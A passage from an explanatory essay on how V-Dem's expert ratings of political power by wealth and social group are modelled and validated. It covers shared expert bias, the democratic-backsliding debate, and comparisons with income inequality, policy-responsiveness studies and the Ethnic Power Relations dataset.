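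This also makes the steps on the 0 to 4 version uneven. With the example's thresholds, a rise of half a point on the latent scale adds 0.48 to the 0 to 4 score of a country in the middle, but only 0.11 for a country near the top whose latent estimate rises from 2.5 to 3. V-Dem recommends the latent estimates for statistical work, although Coppedge and colleagues report that the two versions typically correlate at 0.98 or higher.

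### Tests with simulated experts

Nobody knows the true distribution of power in any real country, so the scores can't be checked against it. Marquardt and Pemstein, who both helped develop V-Dem's model, therefore tested several models on simulated ratings. They took the question on political killings, treated the average rating for each country and year as the truth, and kept the real pattern of which experts had rated which countries. They generated ratings with 21 combinations of errors and repeated the whole exercise three times. In the mildest case, all the experts had the same thresholds and were equally reliable. In the worst cases for reliability, about 18 percent of the experts tended to give higher ratings when the true value was lower.

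The plain average came about as close to the truth as the more complicated models when the experts differed little, but models that estimated reliability did much better when it varied a lot. Models that gave each expert separate thresholds, as V-Dem's does, were generally the safest choice. A simpler model that gives each expert a single strictness figure did better when some experts were extremely strict or lenient across the whole scale, with gaps larger than the distance between the lowest and highest thresholds.

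Marquardt and Pemstein also varied how much the experts' ratings overlapped across countries. The choice of model often mattered less when every simulated expert rated all years for each country that the real expert had covered. When each expert rated only one country, the item response models were still more accurate than the average, but their errors remained substantial if experts' standards differed widely. V-Dem's real data, as of 2016, fell between these two cases. For 18 percent of the observations on political killings, none of the experts had rated any other country.

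These tests favour V-Dem's approach in one respect, because the simulated experts rated in much the way the models assume. *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys* (Marquardt and Pemstein, 2021) therefore simulated experts who arrive at their ratings in other ways, and the results were similar. The average did as well as the layered models when experts made small errors and worse when they made large ones. The intervals from layered item response models were also often more likely than those from the main alternative to contain the true value. Models without the layers performed poorly in most of the tests, which suggests that V-Dem's somewhat arbitrary assumptions about thresholds improve the estimates.

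In the earlier study, the estimates that the six item response models produced from real ratings of political killings correlated with the plain averages at between 0.89 and 0.99. The choice of method therefore makes little difference to which countries broadly do well or badly. It matters more for close comparisons and for countries with fewer than five experts.

### Errors that all the experts share

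The simulations did not test what happens when a country's experts all err in the same direction, because the true values were themselves based on average ratings and the typical simulated expert was right once the model had adjusted for strictness. If relying on the merchants' newspapers leads all five of Torrin's experts to perceive the country 0.6 too high on the latent scale, every $\tilde{y}_{ctr}$ in the weighted average rises by 0.6. The starting estimate rises too, because it comes from the same ratings. The score ends up nearly 0.6 too high, and the uncertainty interval is no wider than before.

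Recruiting more experts who read the same newspapers would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Vignettes can't help either, because they don't test what experts know about the real country. Marquardt and Pemstein's best remedy is to choose experts who are unbiased or whose biases differ, which they describe as "both hard-to-do and hard-to-check".

The model can even give less weight to the one expert who is right. If only Pask finds out that the merchants' lawyer drafts the tariff laws, she may lower her ratings when nobody else does. The model can't distinguish this departure from her colleagues' pattern from carelessness. A single disagreement would hardly affect her reliability estimate, but the ratings of an expert who is often right when the others are wrong would gradually count for less.

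V-Dem's yearly quality check would also fail to catch a whole panel that had missed the same thing. Since version 13, V-Dem has used the model to predict each expert's latest ratings from that person's past behaviour and the other experts' new ratings, and its staff investigate the most surprising cases. This is good at catching someone who clicks through the survey at random. The staff are reluctant to overrule anyone, and V-Dem has removed the ratings of fewer than a dozen people out of more than 5,000.

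The model makes other simplifying assumptions about individual experts. It uses one set of thresholds for Pask across all countries and years, although she may judge Halvia more gently than her own country. It also uses one reliability figure for her on the question, although she probably knows much more about 2020 than about 2005. Finally, it assumes that her errors in different periods are unrelated. But if she always underestimates the merchants, the same error will recur in each period, and merging the years solves only part of that problem.

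### From the two indicators to the top index

Many users see the wealth and social-group indicators only through an index that contains both. V-Dem builds its equal access index from these two indicators and the matching one on gender. It combines them using factor analysis, which estimates a common factor behind several related measures, and repeats the analysis on 600 draws from the measurement model so that the uncertainty in the scores carries over into the index.

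V-Dem reports how much of each indicator's variance the common factor fails to explain: 0.454 for wealth, 0.479 for social group and 0.574 for gender. Nearly half of the variation in the wealth indicator is therefore specific to it. If each indicator has a variance of 1, these figures also imply how far the common factor falls when the wealth indicator drops by one standard deviation and the other two stay where they are:

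$$\frac{\sqrt{0.546}\,/\,0.454}{1 + \frac{0.546}{0.454} + \frac{0.521}{0.479} + \frac{0.426}{0.574}} \approx 0.40$$

The numbers 0.546, 0.521 and 0.426 are the shares of variance that the factor explains. If power shifted towards the rich but its distribution by social group and gender stayed the same, the index would therefore move by about 40 percent as much, measured in standard deviations.

Each indicator is also part of an exclusion index, along with questions about civil liberties and access to public services, state jobs and state contracts. The indicator's unshared variance in its index is 0.601 for wealth and 0.511 for social group. The wealth figure is the highest of the five components in its index, so political power seems only loosely connected to the other ways poor people can be excluded. V-Dem did not update its exclusion survey for versions 15 and 16, so these indices are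 probably of limited use for the most recent years.

The equal access index is one of three parts of V-Dem's egalitarian component. The other two concern equal protection of rights and the equal distribution of resources such as education and health care. V-Dem then combines this component with its index of electoral democracy to get the egalitarian democracy index. If $P$ is electoral democracy and $E$ is the egalitarian component, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is

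$$D = 0.25\,P^{1.585} + 0.25\,E + 0.5\,P^{1.585}E$$

The first two terms add to a country's score for elections or equality alone, and the third adds more when the country has both. Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with a $P$ of 0.5 and perfect equality would score 0.5.

A country with an electoral democracy score of 0.85, for which $P^{1.585}$ is about 0.773, and an egalitarian component of 0.80 has an egalitarian democracy index of 0.702. If the component falls to 0.75, the index falls by about 0.03, to 0.671. If the three parts of the component count equally and the other two stay the same, the equal access index has to fall by 0.15 to lower the component by that 0.05.

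The effect is even smaller in less democratic countries, because the third term shrinks as $P$ falls. With an electoral democracy score of 0.30, the same fall in the egalitarian component would lower the top index by only 0.016. The wealth indicator itself is therefore a better starting point for seeing whether wealth is gaining political power, because averaging has not yet reduced the change.

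## Whether the experts agree and whether their standards drift

Using the wealth indicator on its own avoids the dilution in the larger indices but leaves fewer ratings to cancel out mistakes. The score depends on about five experts, so it matters how closely they agree and whether they apply the same standard from year to year. Researchers have tested V-Dem's experts on both. None of the tests described here singles out the wealth or social-group question, so the results apply to these two indicators only if experts answer these questions much as they answer the others.

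### How much experts disagree

Little and Meng found in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that when several experts answer the same V-Dem question about the same country and year, the standard deviation of their ratings is usually 20 to 25 percent of the scale, or 0.8 to 1 point on a scale from 0 to 4. For example, if five experts answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the standard deviation is 0.84. On the wealth question, two of those experts would be saying that the rich have a "dominant hold" on power, while another would be saying that poorer people have a significant degree of it.

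Some of this spread comes from differences in strictness, which V-Dem's model is designed to remove. If the rest consisted of independent mistakes, the average of five ratings would have a standard error of about $0.84/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.38$. So a gap of two or three tenths between two countries' averages is weak evidence of a real difference, even if no expert is biased.

### Who the reliable experts are

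V-Dem gives more weight to reliable experts, which would be a problem if reliability depended on something like an expert's sex. In *What makes experts reliable?*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2019) tested for this in V-Dem's data, which by then drew on more than 3,000 experts. They drew six questions at random, and included one on women's freedom of discussion because they thought male and female experts were most likely to differ on questions about women. The other five were about oversight of the executive, the autonomy of opposition parties, the reasons officials give for decisions, the government's independence from other states and the harassment of journalists. For each question, they estimated every expert's reliability and tested which characteristics predicted it, allowing for the country and year.

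Most of the experts' characteristics predicted very little about their reliability. Women were about as reliable as men, and neither age nor the number of ratings an expert had submitted made a consistent difference. Experts living abroad did about as well as residents, which helps V-Dem in repressive countries where it struggles to find independent residents.

Experts who varied their ratings more were more reliable on all six questions, which was the clearest result. This makes sense, since someone who barely changes a rating over a century will miss most of what happened. The comparison with experts who never changed a rating was less clear, perhaps because some countries really are stable. Confident experts were more reliable on five of the six questions. Marquardt and colleagues also found that experts who had described Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable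 on four questions but slightly more reliable on the other two.

The country and year being rated also explained 16 to 22 percent of the variation in reliability on their own, so V-Dem can probably remove only some of the noise in its ratings by choosing better experts.

The model estimates experts' reliability from how closely their ratings follow the pattern of other experts' ratings, so it could give women low reliability scores if they saw politics differently from men, even if they were equally right. Marquardt and colleagues designed the test partly to catch this and, reassuringly, found no sign of it. But they did not test experts' own wealth, ethnicity or religion, which seem more relevant to the two indicators. If the model gave less weight to Torrin's only expert from a small language community because that expert noticed exclusion the others overlook, this study could not have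 detected the problem.

### Harsher judges at home

Every V-Dem expert also completes a questionnaire about their background and their views on democracy. Coppedge and colleagues tested whether the answers predict how experts rate countries, and only country of origin did so consistently. Domestic experts rated more harshly than foreign ones, but Coppedge and colleagues don't report by how much.

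Because the model uses one set of thresholds per expert, it can fail to detect an expert who is strict only about their own country. If Pask rated every vignette the same way as a foreign colleague but judged Torrin more severely, the model would attribute her low ratings to conditions in Torrin rather than to her strictness.

This difference between domestic and foreign experts could distort measured changes over time if the mix of experts changes. If two residents leave Torrin's panel and two foreigners replace them, the score might rise even though the merchants are as powerful as before. The difference could also raise the scores of repressive countries, where V-Dem relaxes its rule that most experts should be nationals or residents. But domestic experts may be harsher because they know more, since a foreigner reading Torrin's laws could easily miss who wrote them.

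Political sympathies are another possible source of bias. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of V-Dem's corruption indicators by McMann and co-authors, part of their framework for assessing the quality of expert data. Experts with a stronger commitment to liberal democracy were no more likely than others to rate liberal countries as less corrupt, and supporters of free markets did not favour free-market economies. This is encouraging, but the wealth question is a harder test because experts' views on markets and redistribution probably affect what they count as excessive influence by the rich more than what they count as a bribe.

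### When everyone changes at once

These tests all compare experts with one another, so they can't detect a change that affects all of them. Little and Meng suspect one has happened. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy declined modestly in the decade to 2021, as did the scores of Freedom House, a US organisation that also relies on expert judgement. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that require little judgement and found hardly any.

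Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly steady rate since about 2000, and the winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached their term limits 234 times. They seriously tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but the number murdered fell from about 2008. Little and Meng also averaged twelve factual indicators into an index, which generally kept rising after 2000 while the expert-based scores slipped.

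One possible explanation is that leaders have switched to subtler methods that these facts don't capture. Little and Meng doubt this, because leaders who had become better at rigging the system should be winning more elections. They think experts have probably become more pessimistic, at least partly because of the news. In one dataset of reported attacks on democracy, the average number of events per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018.

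Their argument is easier to see if the expert's error is split into two parts:

$$\tilde{y}_{ctr} = z_{ct} + u_t + v_{ctr}$$

As before, $z_{ct}$ is the country's true position and $\tilde{y}_{ctr}$ is what the expert perceives. The new term $u_t$ is an error that all experts share in period $t$, and $v_{ctr}$ is the expert's individual error. With many experts, the individual errors largely cancel out, and the average change across countries is approximately

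$$\Delta\bar{y}_t \approx \Delta\bar{z}_t + \Delta u_t$$

A constant bias therefore doesn't distort the trend. If every expert always perceives countries as 0.3 worse than they are, the change from one year to the next is still correct. But if this pessimism grows from zero to 0.3 over a decade, scores fall by 0.3 even if the countries haven't changed. Increasingly strict standards have the same effect, since raising every threshold by 0.3 produces the same ratings as lowering every perception by 0.3.

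A shared error cancels out when one country is compared with others in the same year, so a user could track Torrin relative to the world average. But this also removes any real change that happens everywhere at once. If wealth gained political influence in most countries over the same few years, the relative scores would hardly move. The absolute scores would fall, but a user couldn't easily tell whether power or the experts' mood had changed.

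### V-Dem's reply

Knutsen and nine co-authors, all involved in V-Dem, first criticized the factual index. It gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, because only four of the twelve indicators had data for China and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey gets its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. In the index, 43 percent of country-years lack data for at least a quarter of the indicators, and data are more often missing where V-Dem records a decline. Little and Meng had warned against using the index to score individual countries, but these problems are serious for a global average too.

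Factual indicators also involve judgement. In the election database that supplies several of them, two people coding the same case agreed 83 percent of the time on average, with a range of 58 to 98 percent across questions.

These criticisms weaken Little and Meng's benchmark, but the experts could still be biased. Knutsen and colleagues concede that V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct the scores if all of a country's experts became stricter together. They doubt this has happened, since V-Dem asks specialists narrow questions with defined answers instead of asking them how democratic a country is. This defence is weaker for the wealth question, where an expert must form an overall picture from six kinds of evidence.

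They also tested the ratings directly. If a general mood were responsible, they argue, scores should have fallen fairly evenly across countries. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries had a clear fall in electoral democracy, 11 had a clear rise and more than 100 had no clear change. The declines also varied by subject. Ratings of free expression, censorship and the repression of civil society fell most often, while ratings of matters such as vote buying were among the least likely to fall.

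This is good evidence against a large, uniform bias. A small bias would be harder to rule out, because it could fall within most countries' uncertainty intervals and still tip a few borderline cases into a clear decline. The pattern across subjects is more convincing. Little and Meng's own data also show some deterioration in press freedom, with more journalists in jail.

For a single question like the one on wealth, even a uniform shift in experts' standards might change ratings in some countries and not others. Suppose experts' thresholds are 1 unit apart on the latent scale and everyone becomes 0.2 stricter. About one expert in five would be close enough to a threshold to lower a rating. If the experts' positions are independent, nobody would lower a rating in about a third of five-person panels, while three or more people would do so in about 6 percent. The countries rated by that 6 percent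 would seem to have had a local shift of power.

Knutsen and colleagues next checked whether experts had revised their old ratings, since an expert who had become more pessimistic might decide that their earlier ratings were too generous. They compared the 2019 and 2023 releases for the 23 expert questions behind the electoral democracy index. The reported revision rate was below 1.4 percent on every question, and the revisions were not consistently downward.

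This test is less decisive than it looks, because revising old answers takes effort and experts may leave them unchanged even if they no longer agree with them. A trend is most distorted when an expert applies a stricter standard to this year but leaves the previous ten years' ratings unchanged, which creates a false decline. The false decline would disappear if the expert also lowered the old ratings to match.

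In another test, Knutsen and colleagues examined yearly changes in the electoral democracy index over the past century. They expected a shared bias to make countries' scores move more in step, but the changes have, if anything, become more varied. However, a bias that lowered every country's score by the same amount would not affect the spread of these changes. It would appear only in the average change, which was tiny in any single year but could still add up over a decade if it kept the same direction.

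They also questioned Little and Meng's evidence about media coverage, since real attacks on democracy would both increase coverage and lower expert ratings. Academic interest in backsliding, as measured by search results, rose years after the ratings began to fall, so it is unlikely to have started the decline.

The evidence seems to point to a real but modest decline, though the expert scores may also be slightly biased. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues reached a similar result in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), where they used observable facts to predict the scores in three well-known democracy datasets, including V-Dem's. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less sharply than some of the originals. Notably, two of the four researchers, Gerring and Pemstein, also co-wrote the reply to Little and Meng. In their closing response, *What We Do and Do Not Know about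 Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng state that everyone in the debate agrees that democracy is eroding or breaking down in at least some countries.

The dispute is only about electoral democracy, and the electoral democracy index includes neither the wealth nor the social-group indicator. V-Dem evidently regards the general problem as open to study, since it refers users of its methodology to a detailed analysis by Tetteh and Edgell (2024) of how plausible it is that experts' errors change over time.

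### Why vague questions are more exposed

Dramatic events in a country can also affect its ratings. *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators* (Weidmann 2024) used V-Dem's records of when experts submitted their answers to test whether events just before that date influenced how they rated the past. They did, but the effect was small and mostly confined to questions directly related to the event. So if a newspaper exposes a merchant's bribe to a minister the week before Pask logs in, she might lower a few of her ratings of past years on wealth and power, but probably not those on religious freedom. Weidmann's result is about events within a country, so it doesn't show whether experts everywhere have become gloomier.

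Such influences can affect the answers to some questions more than others. Experts can look up whether a party boycotted an election, but nobody publishes a list of the decisions that rich people influenced, so experts answering the wealth question have to rely more on a general impression.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose an expert has specific evidence pointing to position $x$ and a general impression pointing to $m$. If $p_x$ and $p_m$ measure how precise each of them is, the best combined judgement is

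$$\frac{p_x x + p_m m}{p_x + p_m}$$

Suppose months of gloomy news lower the general impression by 0.5. If the specific evidence is nine times as precise as the impression, the judgement falls by only 0.05. If the two are equally precise, it falls by 0.25. These figures are invented, but the same news could plausibly have several times as much effect on a question with little hard evidence as on one with plenty.

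Knutsen and colleagues found a related difference between two V-Dem questions. They found no systematic pattern in how much experts disagreed about election boycotts. But experts disagreed more about whether an election was free and fair overall when rating more recent years, less democratic countries and countries with more freedom of expression. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that only highly subjective questions are vulnerable to systematic disagreement. The wealth question seems to be one of these. The social-group question may be a little less vulnerable, because an expert can at least count how many ministers come from each region or language community.

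Observable facts also help researchers correct drift after it has happened. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss's work on human rights. As monitoring improved, reports included more abuses, and experts who relied on them rated governments more harshly. Fariss built a model that allows standards to change over time, but it needs some variables that the changing standards do not affect. Such variables are hard to identify for the influence of wealth.

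Vignettes, in which experts rate invented countries, could fill part of this gap. If experts rated the same invented country lower in 2026 than in 2016, their standards would probably have tightened. But if the news had made Torrin look worse without changing Pask's standards, her ratings of the invented country would stay the same.

### What the yearly screening catches

Besides comparing each expert's new ratings with the model's predictions, V-Dem's staff look for several specific warning signs after each update:

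- an expert gives flat, unchanging ratings on many questions where colleagues report change, or enters a repeating sequence of numbers;
- an expert makes large revisions to past years on many questions, all in the same direction, and colleagues do not;
- an expert's ratings for the latest years jump across the board.

Between 1,200 and 1,700 experts take part in a typical update. For each of the last two signs, staff usually examine less than 1 percent of these experts, or at most 17 people. Before overruling an expert, they look for events that might explain the ratings, such as a coup or a revolution. If they find none, they reassess the expert against the original recruitment criteria. As a last resort, the project's leaders give the expert's ratings zero weight, which they have done for fewer than a dozen experts in ten years. V-Dem keeps the original ratings in its archive.

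This restraint helps anyone looking for early signs of a shift. If Pask sharply lowers her wealth rating and leaves her other answers alone, she is unlikely to trigger a check that looks for jumps across many questions, so her warning will stay in the data. A careless answer that affects only one question will also stay in.

These checks would miss a change of mood shared by the experts as easily as a shared blind spot. V-Dem's researchers and regional managers also compare each year's scores with the previous release and look for results that seem wrong. They might notice a strange jump this way, but they read much the same news as the experts, so their own mood may have changed too.

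### Agreement and accuracy

If two experts rate the same country in the same period, the difference between their perceptions is

$$\tilde{y}_{ct1} - \tilde{y}_{ct2} = v_{ct1} - v_{ct2}$$

The true position $z_{ct}$ and the shared error $u_t$ both drop out, as would a blind spot that only Torrin's experts share. Close agreement, after allowing for differences in strictness, therefore suggests that individual errors are small and that another panel with similar sources would probably produce a similar score. This matters because a score that depended on which five people V-Dem recruited would be of little use.

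Agreement among the experts can't show that they are right. Marquardt and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability and accuracy, and call a direct test of accuracy "an impossible task" with V-Dem's data because there is nothing concrete to check the answers against. Agreement is more persuasive when the experts draw on different sources. If a tax lawyer, a historian of the tenants' leagues and a foreign trade specialist all conclude that Torrin's merchants have become more powerful, they are less likely to share a mistake than three people who read the same front page. They could still share some assumptions, so comparing the scores with evidence that doesn't come from the experts is a stronger check.

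## How the scores compare with other evidence of unequal power

Researchers have two main ways to check the scores against outside evidence, though neither can settle whether a score is right. They can compare the scores with other measures of roughly the same thing. They can also test whether the scores match what theory predicts, for example that the rich have more political power in countries where they receive a larger share of income.

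Agreement between two measures is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose the things they measure have a true correlation of $\rho$, and that shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of the variation in the two datasets are real, while the rest is independent error. The correlation that a researcher observes is then

$$r = \rho\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

If 40 percent of the variation in each dataset is error, and the errors are independent, two measures of exactly the same thing will correlate at only 0.6. A low correlation could therefore mean that the data are noisy or that the datasets measure different things. A high correlation is more reassuring, but if the people behind both datasets read the same newspapers, their shared mistakes will also raise the correlation.

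The scores can also be compared with what theory predicts, but the theory may be wrong. Some political scientists expect income inequality to give the rich more power, while others expect it to provoke the poor into organising and gaining power themselves. A correlation between the scores and income inequality can't confirm both the measure and the theory at once, because using it as evidence for one requires assuming the other is right.

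### Tests of the egalitarian index

*Democracy for All* (Sigman and Lindberg 2018) introduced the V-Dem index of egalitarian democracy and compared its parts with data from other organisations. Both indicators belong to one of those parts, the equal access index. The table gives that index's correlations with some outside measures, with signs reversed where a high figure means a worse result.

| Outside measure | Correlation with equal access |
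|---|---|
| Average years of schooling | 0.66 |
| Political rights (Freedom House) | 0.61 |
| Civil liberties (Freedom House) | 0.60 |
| Income equality (Gini coefficient) | 0.56 |
| Infant survival | 0.52 |
| GDP per person | 0.45 |
| Workers' rights (CIRI human rights data) | 0.44 |

None of these measures who holds power, and countries that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so the correlation with schooling is weak evidence that the experts judged power correctly. The low figure for workers' rights is a little worrying, since unions are one of the main ways for poorer people to gain influence. Sigman and Lindberg suggest that either their index is weak on this point or workers' rights are less closely related to what it measures than one might think.

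The differences between the parts of the index are more informative. V-Dem's equal distribution index, which covers things like health care and education, correlates more strongly with income equality (0.63) and schooling (0.77) than equal access does, and less strongly with Freedom House's political rights (0.46). One would expect this pattern if experts can distinguish who gets resources from who gets power. But they don't separate the two completely. The wealth indicator correlates with equal distribution at 0.74 and the social-group indicator at 0.68, although neither is part of that index.

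Some countries also depart from the general pattern in ways that make sense. India and several African countries have more equal access to power than their distribution of resources would suggest. Parts of the Middle East and Central Asia show the reverse, and Sigman and Lindberg think that small ruling groups there share out oil money to stay in power. In the United States, equal access rose in the 1920s and 1930s, after women won the vote, and again in the late 1960s. The first rise is weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because every expert on the United States knows when women won the vote.

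The same study measured how far the experts agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.42 for the wealth question and 0.45 for the social-group question, compared with about 0.54 for the questions on equality in education and health. These figures are for the raw ratings, before V-Dem's model adjusts for differences in how strictly experts rate, but they are consistent with the idea that experts find it harder to judge influence than access to schools and clinics.

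Sigman and Lindberg also tested whether an expert's background predicts their ratings. Experts who believed in the free market rated access to power as slightly more equal, and government employees rated it as slightly less equal.

### Income inequality and the wealth indicator

Correlations like these can't separate income inequality from everything else that varies between countries. Cole's *Poor and powerless* tries to do this for the wealth indicator, using 2,640 yearly observations of 136 countries between 1981 and 2011. The basic model is a linear regression:

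$$S_{c,t} = a + b\,G_{c,t-1} + \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{X}_{c,t-1} + u_{c,t}$$

Here $S_{c,t}$ is country $c$'s score in year $t$, which Cole rescales to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $G_{c,t-1}$ is the previous year's Gini coefficient for income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100, and $u_{c,t}$ is the part the model leaves unexplained. $\mathbf{X}_{c,t-1}$ contains the control variables, including GDP per person, democracy, workers' rights, whether the left is in government and the conditions attached to International Monetary Fund loans.

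The estimate of $b$ is −0.023, so a country whose Gini is 10 points higher has a score 0.23 standard deviations lower, other things being equal. This is a modest effect. A country that fully protects workers' rights scores 0.42 standard deviations higher than one that severely restricts them, about the same difference as for a Gini 18 points lower. The model explains 42.5 percent of the variation in scores, and 39.2 percent when Cole leaves out income inequality.

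Power could also affect inequality, since rich people with political influence can cut their own taxes. Cole therefore ran a second version with instrumental variables. It uses only the part of income inequality predicted by infant mortality and the shares of young and old people in the population, on the assumption that these affect the distribution of power only through inequality. The estimate doubles to −0.046. Cole found no clear sign in a statistical test that reverse causation had distorted the first estimate, and so prefers that one, which is smaller and more precise.

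The assumption behind the second version is doubtful. A government that can safely ignore the poor may neglect their clinics, so unequal power could itself raise infant mortality. Cole checked whether the instruments produce conflicting estimates and found no significant conflict, but this check would miss a bias that all the instruments share.

The income data also have problems. The lowest Gini in the sample is 15.4, for Mauritius in 2002, yet Cole's article elsewhere describes Mauritius as having rampant income inequality. Random errors of this kind pull the first estimate towards zero and affect the second less, which may partly explain why the second is larger.

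The link between inequality and power also varies a lot by type of country. In high-income countries, a rise of one standard deviation in the Gini, about 10 points, goes with a fall of about 1.0 standard deviation in the score. The fall is 0.28 in low-income countries and 0.11 in middle-income ones, where it is not statistically significant. When Cole divides countries by political system instead, the fall is 0.28 in democracies and close to zero in autocracies. Cole suggests that scores in autocracies are already so low that inequality can't reduce them much further.

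All of these models pool countries and years, so they rely heavily on differences between countries. They show that more unequal countries tend to have lower scores. They don't establish whether a country's score falls when the gap between its rich and everyone else widens, which is the more important question for anyone hoping to use the indicator as a warning.

### Are experts rating inequality instead of power?

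Experts who infer political power from the sight of villas and slums would produce Cole's result even if inequality had no effect on power. To see why the statistics can't rule it out, suppose that true equality of power is $P = bG$ plus other influences, and that the experts add an inference of their own, so that the score is $S = P + \lambda G$ plus error. Substituting the first into the second gives

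$$S = (b + \lambda)\,G + \text{other terms}$$

The regression estimates $b + \lambda$, the sum of the real effect and the experts' inference. Instrumental variables don't separate the two, because inequality influences the experts' impressions whatever its cause. Cole got similar results with the upper and lower ends of V-Dem's uncertainty intervals, but that check doesn't separate them either, because an inference that all the experts share would move the whole interval.

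Cole finds the correlation weakest in autocracies, although the difference from democracies is not statistically clear. This is some evidence against the objection, at least in its simplest form. If experts relied on visible inequality when they lacked other evidence, the correlation should be strongest in closed countries, where evidence about political influence is hardest to find.

Individual countries' rankings are also hard to explain by inequality alone. Ukraine comes 129th of the 136 countries on Cole's list, although household surveys in the 2000s put its income inequality among the lowest in the world. The experts who rated it were presumably thinking of the oligarchs, a small group of business owners who controlled television channels and financed parties. Niger and Burundi, two of the poorest countries, are in the top ten, so experts don't just assume that poor countries have unequal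 politics.

The objection is harder to answer if experts infer power from a few very visible fortunes, as they could in Ukraine. The Gini misses these fortunes because household surveys rarely reach billionaires, so the score could be a rating of wealth and still have little to do with measured income inequality.

Experts seem to distinguish power from other advantages of being rich. V-Dem has a separate question on whether rich and poor people enjoy the same civil liberties, such as access to the courts and freedom of movement. In Cole's averages, the United States ranks 27th of 133 countries on that question but 59th of 136 on the wealth indicator. If experts answered every question about rich and poor according to how unequal the country looks, the two ranks should be much closer.

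Perhaps the best reply comes from research that uses no expert ratings. *Poor and powerless* cites a 2008 study by Frederick Solt, which used surveys of citizens in 22 countries. Where incomes were more unequal, people reported less interest in politics, discussed it less and voted less, especially if they had low incomes. Participation is only one of the signs of power that V-Dem asks its experts to consider, but Solt's result agrees in direction with Cole's, and experts' impressions can't have caused it.

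A vignette experiment could test the objection directly. V-Dem could give two random groups of experts the same description of an invented country, with the same evidence about who wins political disputes, but mention villas and slums to only one group. Any difference in the average ratings would estimate the experts' inference, $\lambda$.

### Whose preferences become policy

Another line of research compares what people at different income levels want with what governments do. For the United States, the best-known example is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), which covers 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, Gilens and Page estimated the support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of major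 interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years. In simplified form, their model is

$$A_i = a + b_M M_i + b_R R_i + b_I I_i + e_i$$

$A_i$ records whether the government adopted proposal $i$. $M_i$ and $R_i$ are support among middle-income and rich people, $I_i$ is the balance of interest groups, and $e_i$ is the remaining error. Middle-income support alone predicts adoption quite well, but its coefficient $b_M$ drops to almost zero once the model includes $R_i$ and $I_i$, while $b_R$ and $b_I$ stay large. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

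Critics replied that the model can't cleanly separate the influence of rich and middle-income Americans, because the two groups' preferences correlate at nearly 0.8. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that this kind of test can underestimate average citizens' influence even when it is substantial. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way only 53 percent of the time.

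The figure of 53 percent shows that the rich don't simply overrule everyone else, but people who agree with the rich can get what they want without having power themselves. Torrin's citizens get what they want on village roads because the merchants don't mind. If they happened to agree with the merchants on most trade bills too, they would nearly always be on the winning side without having any more influence. Surveys of this kind also leave out proposals that never got far enough for a pollster to ask about them, so they provide little evidence of who sets the agenda.

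Outside the United States, researchers often compare citizens' opinions with those of their representatives. *Poor and powerless* cites a study of 24 democracies by Jan Rosset and co-authors, which found that governments represented people on high incomes best and that poorer people were represented less well where inequality was greater. Noam Lupu and Zach Warner's *Affluence and Congruence* (2022) extended the comparison to about fifty countries over three decades and found that legislators' views were closer to those of affluent citizens than to those of the poor. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell's *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (2024) compared public opinion with policy in many countries and found that policy slightly favored the views of the rich.

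A direct test of the wealth indicator would be whether countries with lower scores have larger gaps between rich and poor on a measure like Lupu and Warner's. The United States allows a rough comparison. Its average score between 1981 and 2011 was 0.12 standard deviations above the mean of Cole's sample, far below Sweden's 1.91. The score is relative to other countries, including Egypt and Honduras, which are both near the bottom of the list, so American politics could favour the rich heavily and still be about average for the world. The score therefore need not conflict with Gilens and Page's conclusion, which is based on the United States alone.

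The two approaches also cover different parts of political power, since V-Dem's experts consider more than policy decisions. A country where poor people vote and organise freely but lose most policy disputes could get a middling score from the experts and a very poor result in a study of responsiveness. Similar opinions don't prove influence either, since a legislator may agree with rich voters because they went to the same schools, even if those voters never asked for anything.

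### Ethnic Power Relations

The social-group indicator has a much closer counterpart in Ethnic Power Relations (EPR), a dataset in which regional experts list the politically relevant ethnic groups in each country since 1946 and classify each group's access to executive power. A group that governs alone has a monopoly or is dominant, and groups that share power are senior or junior partners. Groups outside the government are powerless, discriminated against or self-excluded (running their own breakaway territory).

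*Measuring politically-relevant identity, with and without groups* (Marquardt 2021) compares EPR with the V-Dem indicator. Both are meant to measure how far people's identity determines their access to power, but their methods are quite different.

| | Ethnic Power Relations | Social-group indicator |
|---|---|---|
| What experts classify | Each ethnic group | The country as a whole |
| Which groups count | Those on an agreed list | Those each expert considers relevant |
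| Evidence of power | Posts in the national executive | Participation, representation and influence |
| Role of group size | Determines the country's figure | Matters only for whether the rulers are a minority |
| When experts disagree | The project consults more experts | A model combines the ratings |

To get one figure per country, researchers add up the population shares of the included groups. If group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of the population, and $a_g$ is 1 when the group is in government and 0 when it isn't, the included share is

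$$I = \sum_g s_g a_g$$

When a group enters the government, $I$ rises by the group's full share of the population, even if most of its members notice no difference.

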